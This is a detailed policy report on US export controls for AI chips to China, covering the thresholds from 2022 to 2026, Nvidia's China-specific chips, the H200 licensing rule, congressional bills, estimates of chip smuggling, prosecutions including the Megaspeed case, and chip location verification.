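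The rule controlled a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the 600-gigabyte condition along with the presumption of denial for China. BIS evidently set the limits to include the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

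The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800.

Slower links matter because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. Suppose a group of H100s takes 100 hours to train a model and spends 20 of those hours waiting for data from other chips. The H800's links are 2.25 times slower, so the wait would grow to 45 hours and training would take 25 percent longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The 2022 rule made Chinese developers' work harder but still left them with chips that matched the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speed.

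### October 2023: the H20

After consulting its technical advisory committees, BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition and sorted chips into two groups.

- Entry 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- Entry 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

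BIS excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers from the controls, unless their TPP is 4,800 or higher. It also created a license exception for 3A090.b chips and for gaming cards above that limit, which let sellers ship to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead and officials did not object. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, and its slower version for China has a TPP of about 4,700, which is below the limit.

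Both the A800 and the H800 now fell under 3A090.a, though the A800 only narrowly did. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a die as large as the H100's but only 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 1.3 percent below 2,400, the threshold at which 3A090.b covers a chip of that size, and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2. The new limits did not cover link speed or memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and better memory.

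The density limit worked as BIS intended in one respect. Nvidia had to use a large, expensive chip to deliver about a seventh of the computing power, which made training on H20s costly.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 for an H100 and 69 for an H200. Memory speed sets these limits. At two operations per weight for each token, the H100 could compute about 14,000 tokens per second if the weights reached it fast enough.

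A chip serving many users at once can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The H20 then reaches the limit of its arithmetic units at about 37 users, producing around 2,100 tokens per second in total. An H100 passes that total at about 45 users, and its output keeps rising until it serves almost 300. The H20 is therefore faster at giving quick answers to a few users but much slower when the goal is the greatest total output.

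Chips with more memory are better suited to long conversations. The chip stores intermediate results for every token and rereads them each time it generates another. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 16 gigabytes at 8 bits. Once the model's weights are loaded, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left and cannot hold even one such conversation, while an H20 can hold one and an H200 can hold four. AI agents often build up long records of this kind as they work.

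During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed usually limits training speed. A training run that takes about 17 days on 10,000 H100s would take about 114 days on 10,000 H20s.

No single number can rank chips for both jobs. The RTX 4090 has more than twice the TPP of the H20, but only a quarter of its memory and memory bandwidth. Holding the 70-gigabyte model would take at least three RTX 4090s. BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but only when a supplier sells it separately and not when it comes packaged with a processor, so the H20 was unaffected.

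### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia, again by letter, that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. The published limits did not mention either feature. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use.

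Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue in China from the H20 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. President Trump said he had originally asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

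By then, Chinese regulators were the main obstacle to H20 sales. They questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the United States would take a 25 percent cut of the sales. Eight months earlier, his administration had blocked the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 3.3 times the 2023 limit of 4,800.

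### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the H200 decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 stayed on the control list, so a seller still needs a license for every sale.

Two chips that BIS named fall under the ceilings, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's Hopper. It has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

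A seller that wants case-by-case review must show that its exports of a chip to China and Macau are no more than half of its shipments of that chip to US customers, measured by total TPP from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States since launch, it could export up to 500,000. A chip made only for China would have no US sales, so its allowance would be zero, which removes the incentive to design another chip like the H20 under the new ceilings.

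The limit applies to each chip model separately, and American customers also buy newer models, so it does not fix the overall ratio of computing power between the two countries. But a two-to-one ratio would be a small lead. Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods improve fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with half its rival's computing power is about six months behind, compared with 20 months for one with a tenth. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, whereas Sullivan's aim in 2022 had been the largest possible lead.

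The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for the United States. This is hard to verify because TSMC makes the H200 and the first Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a production slot for one could often go to the other.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample instead of every chip. Testing can reveal that a chip is faster than the seller declared, but not who will use it.

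The buyer does most of the user screening. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access. It must also pass on the buyer's procedures for checking customers, describe the site's physical security, and list intended cloud customers located or headquartered in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them to any user the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model trained on the chips for anyone to download, as it does with many of its models.

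BIS imposed a countrywide control in 2022 because it thought sellers could not reliably identify the end use of chips in China. The January rule again relies on sellers and buyers to identify it. BIS said it would routinely check what applicants certify, but it did not explain why sellers and buyers could now identify the end use more reliably.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data center in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will deny the license. The company is therefore more likely to get a license to use the chips in China, where American officials have less access to them, than in a country friendlier to the United States.

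### Whether a fee fits a security control

According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government collects its 25 percent through a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The January rule itself contains no payment terms. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips could go straight to China and avoid the tariff if they did not have to be tested in the United States and exported from there.

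The tariff avoids two legal problems with an ordinary license fee. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any charge for processing or considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exporters because it was a tax, not a fee for services they had used. A tariff is formally a tax on imports, but a court could still ask whether a tariff on chips that are only passing through amounts to an export tax. The 15 percent share of H20 revenue could not be defended as a tax on imports.

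If a Chinese weapons laboratory gets hold of an H200, the danger is the same whether or not the US Treasury received a quarter of the price. Officials should therefore approve or refuse a sale based on whether they think it is safe, regardless of the payment.

A fee makes more sense if each chip does a small, general harm by adding to China's computing power. The government could then set the fee equal to the harm, so that only sales worth more than the harm would go ahead. That would require an estimate of the harm, and nobody has published one. The 15 percent rate was negotiated. The government could also spend the revenue on countering the harm, for example by hiring more enforcement officers, but neither arrangement set money aside for that purpose.

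The 25 percent tariff also fits poorly with the claim that the sales themselves are good for security. BIS stated that the January rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". If selling American chips improves security by taking business from Huawei, the tariff works against that goal by making the chips more expensive or less profitable to sell.

The payments are easier to explain as a way to raise revenue and bargain than as a way to protect national security, and they give officials a financial reason to approve sales. None of this proves that the controls are a pretext, since a government can restrict a chip for security reasons and also take money for allowing sales.

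### What has reached China

BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 license applications a year. By November 2026, Washington had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each may buy up to about 100,000 chips, so the 10 companies could buy about a million in total.

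Few H200s reached China at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler has pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

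Beijing had been blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, but in August it began to admit some case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Keeping them there satisfied Beijing without breaking the American license, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

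Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, equal to about 4 percent of its $57 billion in total sales in the same quarter a year earlier. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume.

Reuters reported that month that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 per chip, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, running all the chips would take about 750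 megawatts before cooling, roughly a seventh of Hong Kong's average electricity demand.

Ten thousand H200s are useful but too few for the largest projects. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take more than nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A company with its full allowance of 100,000 could finish the same run in about a month. So far, the Chinese government's restrictions have kept the benefit to Chinese developers well below what the US government was prepared to allow.

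### Dependence or denial

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He didn't ask the committee to allow any particular sale to China.

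David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the H20 and H200 decisions, applied this reasoning to China. He argued that a complete ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei could use the profits to improve its chips and then compete with American companies in other countries. In his view, selling China chips a generation or more behind the best would deny Huawei that income without giving China the most advanced ones.

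The argument for allowing sales also depends on software. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA system and have written years of code and tools for it. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting some of that code and finding new faults. A Chinese developer who can buy enough Nvidia chips has little reason to switch, so Huawei gets fewer users to find problems and build tools. The United States would also keep some leverage, because it could threaten to cut off supplies later.

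Critics answer that Huawei sells all the AI chips it can make. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and Huawei can supply 600,000. If Nvidia sells them 200,000, Huawei still sells all of its chips, and China ends up with 800,000. Huawei loses sales only after Nvidia has supplied more than 400,000. Until then, American sales mostly add to China's computing power. Even after that, Beijing can tell companies to buy from Huawei first.

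Nvidia's supporters can reply that competition may hurt Huawei even while it sells every chip it makes. Huawei might have to keep its prices down, and developers who had a choice would keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform. These effects are plausible but slow, whereas an H200 adds computing power as soon as a company installs it. Whether the harm to Huawei or the added computing power matters more depends on how soon the decisive advances in AI come.

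The best evidence so far, Beijing's own behavior, counts against the dependence argument. The strategy works only if Chinese companies can buy as many American chips as they want. According to AsiaOne, Beijing restricts imports because it wants to reduce its reliance on US technology, even though its companies need more computing power. Approving imports case by case lets it admit enough H200s to relieve the worst shortages and leave the rest of the market to Huawei. China would then get some benefit from American chips without becoming very dependent on them.

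The United States has also weakened the argument. The threat to cut off supplies is useful only if buyers expect supplies to continue as long as they cooperate. Since 2022 the United States has blocked the A100, then its replacement, the A800, and then, for three months, the H20. A Chinese company planning a data center to last five years has good reason to want a domestic supplier, whatever it thinks of Nvidia's chips.

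The same evidence makes the critics' fears less urgent for now, since chips in a Hong Kong warehouse are not being used to train AI models. Their objection to the policy still stands, because Beijing could let the chips in at any time.

### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act, led by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

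For Blackwell chips, the bill would replace a presumption of denial, which BIS can change at any time, with a ban that the administration could not lift on its own. The bill would not ban the H200, but Congress could review future licenses for it. A companion bill, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to track exported chips, and another, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

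In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China, much as the January rule now requires for the H200.

Lawmakers put the three new bills into the next defense bill in July 2026, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on December 3, the day Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the committee about smuggled chips. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren,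 the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and accused the administration of letting him.

A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published the same day found that 57 percent of Americans wanted strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent did not, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defense bill included all three measures and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

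## Diversion: how controlled chips reach China and how much is known

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its license or the export rules do not allow. For AI chips, it has mostly involved servers ordered for Southeast Asia that ended up in China. Published estimates suggest that several hundred thousand chips had reached China this way by the end of 2025, but the upper end of the most detailed estimate is more than five times the lower end.

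### Smuggling, resale, front companies and rental

The simplest method is direct smuggling, in which someone ships chips to China without a license, usually under a false customs description. The sender knows from the start that the shipment is illegal.

Resale through a third country can begin with a lawful sale, as when a Malaysian company buys servers and it or a broker later sends them to China. That second shipment is a reexport and needs its own license. The original seller broke the law only if it knew of the plan or was aware of a high probability of it, which is hard to prove when the servers have changed hands several times. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

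Malaysia has required its own permit for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers at the airport seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that the shipper had declared as "computer components" bound for another Asian destination. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October, in which the shipper called the servers electric components.

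A front company is a buyer that exists to hide the real customer. Even the first sale is illegal, because the front company lies to the seller about who will receive the goods.

A Chinese company can also have another firm order chips from a factory, which then makes the Chinese company's own design without knowing whose it is. The foreign direct product rule still applies because the factory uses American equipment, even though no American-designed chip crosses a border.

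Renting chips abroad was generally not diversion before November 2026. The servers stayed in Malaysia, where the rules allowed them to be, while a customer in China sent data to them and received results. The export rules covered movements of goods, software and technology, and BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time is a service they don't cover. The two main limits were that neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent could be headquartered in China without a license, and that the owner could not knowingly support prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule then placed restrictions on large rentals to Chinese companies.

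Counts of smuggled chips leave out rented ones, which affects every figure below. Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Since 2020, TSMC has needed a US license to make advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

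Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Huawei puts two in each Ascend 910C, which has about 80 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed. Two million dies would make at most a million processors, together about as fast as 800,000 H100s. Some dies fail during assembly, and Huawei's chips often perform below their specifications. Even so, one concealed order may have given China about as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips combined.

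TSMC could have faced a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to an April 2025 Reuters report cited in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute.

BIS responded with a foundry due diligence rule, published in January 2025, a day after the Diffusion Rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Before the rule, a foundry could largely rely on what its customer said about a chip's performance. It must now presume that any logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometers or better is a controlled AI chip for data centers, unless one of several conditions applies.

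One condition is that BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorized, mostly because it is based in a partner country. Another is that the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule allows higher counts in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

Counting transistors is useful because a packaging company can estimate the number without knowing what the chip does. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimeter. A die of 600 square millimeters at 90 million per square millimeter counts as 54 billion transistors, well over the limit. The iPhone 15 Pro's processor has 19 billion and is under the limit, while the H100 has 80 billion. Splitting a design into smaller dies does not avoid the limit, because it applies to everything in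 the finished package.

The rule moves the burden of proof from BIS to the foundry and its customer. It still depends on the packaging company telling the truth, so BIS limited that role to firms it has approved and to foundries that package chips outside China.

### Estimates of scale

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after BIS tightened the chip limits in October 2023. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024.

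CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It produced the estimate by simulating two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large quantities directly from server makers and sending some of the chips on to China. The estimate's main weakness is that its inputs came largely from a few press investigations, whose sources were often the smugglers.

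As a check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and likely unreliable. A seller may advertise chips it does not have, and two sellers may list the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Like ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and three times what China got from legal imports of the H20 before the April 2025 ban.

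Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First it added up the chips in alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The result depends heavily on that last adjustment. If 200,000 H100-equivalents reached China in the known cases, the total would be 250,000 if those cases were 80 percent of all smuggling, but 2 million if they were 10 percent. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

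The second calculation started from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each handled about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. Its median was about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 for the calculation from known cases.

The agreement among the three estimates is reassuring but weaker than it looks, because they share much of their evidence. Epoch AI modeled the market calculation on the earlier CNAS work, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk also started his estimate from the CNAS figure for 2024. An error in the original press reports could therefore affect all three.

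| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as compared by Epoch AI | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, as compared by Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on smugglers' accounts. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have more reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia than servers entering China. This explanation also fits the false declarations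 in the Malaysian seizures. But customs data do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and two countries' figures for the same trade seldom match exactly.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They repeated the figure in December. It comes from the firm's commercial model of where each chip is made and where it goes, and they gave no range.

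The number of chips implied by a gigawatt figure depends on the chip model. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. B200s need about 1.8 kilowatts each, so the same power would run roughly 830,000 of them, with the arithmetic speed of 1.9 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put the total at up to 1.5 million chips. All of these figures are far above Epoch AI's median, though the SemiAnalysis figure also includes most of 2026.

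Some of the supporting data are public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. The paper estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

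$11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With eight B200s per server, they would hold 220,000 chips and draw about 400 megawatts, just over a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on earlier years and on data that outsiders cannot check. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is reexports from the United States.

At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in documents. It found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. Most of those institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS considers its counts almost certainly far too low, but they are the best documented.

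Amodei argues that a buyer can hide $1 billion of chip trade but not easily $10 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips would have cost about $14 billion, at roughly $30,000 a chip. The trade showed up in customs data and eventually in indictments, but apparently too late to stop most of it. Even so, smuggling has not brought China close to parity with the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, and the American share at 72 percent.

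### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

By November 17, 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The sums involved grew quickly from one case to the next.

In August 2025 prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals who ran a company called ALX Solutions. They allegedly sent AI chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, while the payments came from Hong Kong and China. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at about 1,600 H100s. In November prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that sold no real estate, to ship chips through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors alleged that 400 A100s had reached China and that officials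 had stopped two further shipments, of H100s and H200s.

A Texas case produced one of the first convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Prosecutors said Hsu and the company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The largest case, *United States v. Liaw*, began in New York in March 2026. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, more than it could have stored or used, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They gave a specific figure only for the servers diverted in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy copies of servers that were already in China, according to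 The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used companies he controlled to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and for customers in China. The department says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives.

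These claims are still allegations. If prosecutors prove them, the case will support BIS's concern that chips sold to civilian buyers can reach the Chinese military.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the servers would end up. Prosecutors said the transactions came to $390 million. Singapore is not obliged to enforce American export controls, so it charged the men with lying to the suppliers rather than with sending chips to China. According to Grunewald, one of the accused is the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and he has pleaded not guilty.

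Prosecutions often come a year or more after the chips have left, and they rarely recover the chips. They can still deter smugglers, but the profits are high. Epoch AI lists one broker who resold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and can sell them for $150 million. If officials intercept a quarter of them, the smuggler still makes $12.5 million. Officials would have to intercept a third to eliminate the profit through interception alone. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the prospect of prison, which is weak for people who live in China.

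### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald summarizes. It rented chips located in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally lawful. Investigators suspect it also sent some chips to China.

The Commerce Department says it opened an investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

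After Singapore detained a Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer asked the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed what was happening, Bloomberg reported. The case later moved to the Justice Department, but this sequence does not show that Nvidia's inquiry caused the transfer. BIS can impose civil penalties, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so a serious case would normally go there. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

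In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

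The dispute also affects the national estimates, because the missing Megaspeed chips made up about 40 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases, although Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none had reached China. If Nvidia did find them all, the list would shrink considerably. But the December indictment alleges a second channel, in which Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. Chips bought that way might not appear in an audit of what Nvidia sold Megaspeed.

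If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Megaspeed needed licenses for its purchases even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, and Alibaba reportedly lent the company money against its Malaysian business. A loan or a Chinese shareholder does not by itself show where a company has its headquarters.

Oreskovic notes that the indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The indictment charges three people but not Megaspeed, and it does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

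### Inspectors and their budget

BIS checks on buyers mainly through end-use visits. An official visits before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive, confirms that the buyer is a real business and looks for the goods. Each visit needs the host government's cooperation, and in China the Commerce Ministry decides whether and when visits happen. BIS has carried out somewhat more than 1,000 of these checks a year, covering controlled goods of all kinds. For years a single export control officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

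A check shows where the goods are on one day, and the alleged dummy servers suggest that even this can be faked if the inspector looks only at cases and labels. Electricity use is harder to fake. Grunewald observes that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand, where the buyer was reportedly based, had only a few hundred megawatts of total data center capacity. A seller could have compared these figures before shipping.

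BIS's budget was $191 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in that one case. About $55 million of it went to export enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported deals. It urged Congress to grant the White House's request for $313 million in 2026, but Congress approved $235 million. CNAS also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, who may know about a false end user long before an inspector does, and a requirement to notify BIS whenever controlled chips change owners.

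More money would help BIS most if it knew where to look, but smuggling routes change. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly halted AI server shipments to all four. Morales reports in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) that smugglers have since begun looking to Europe.

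### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification would get evidence of a chip's location from the chip itself, whatever route it took. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took. Nobody can record an answer in advance because the number is new each time, and no other device can answer for the chip because only that chip has the key.

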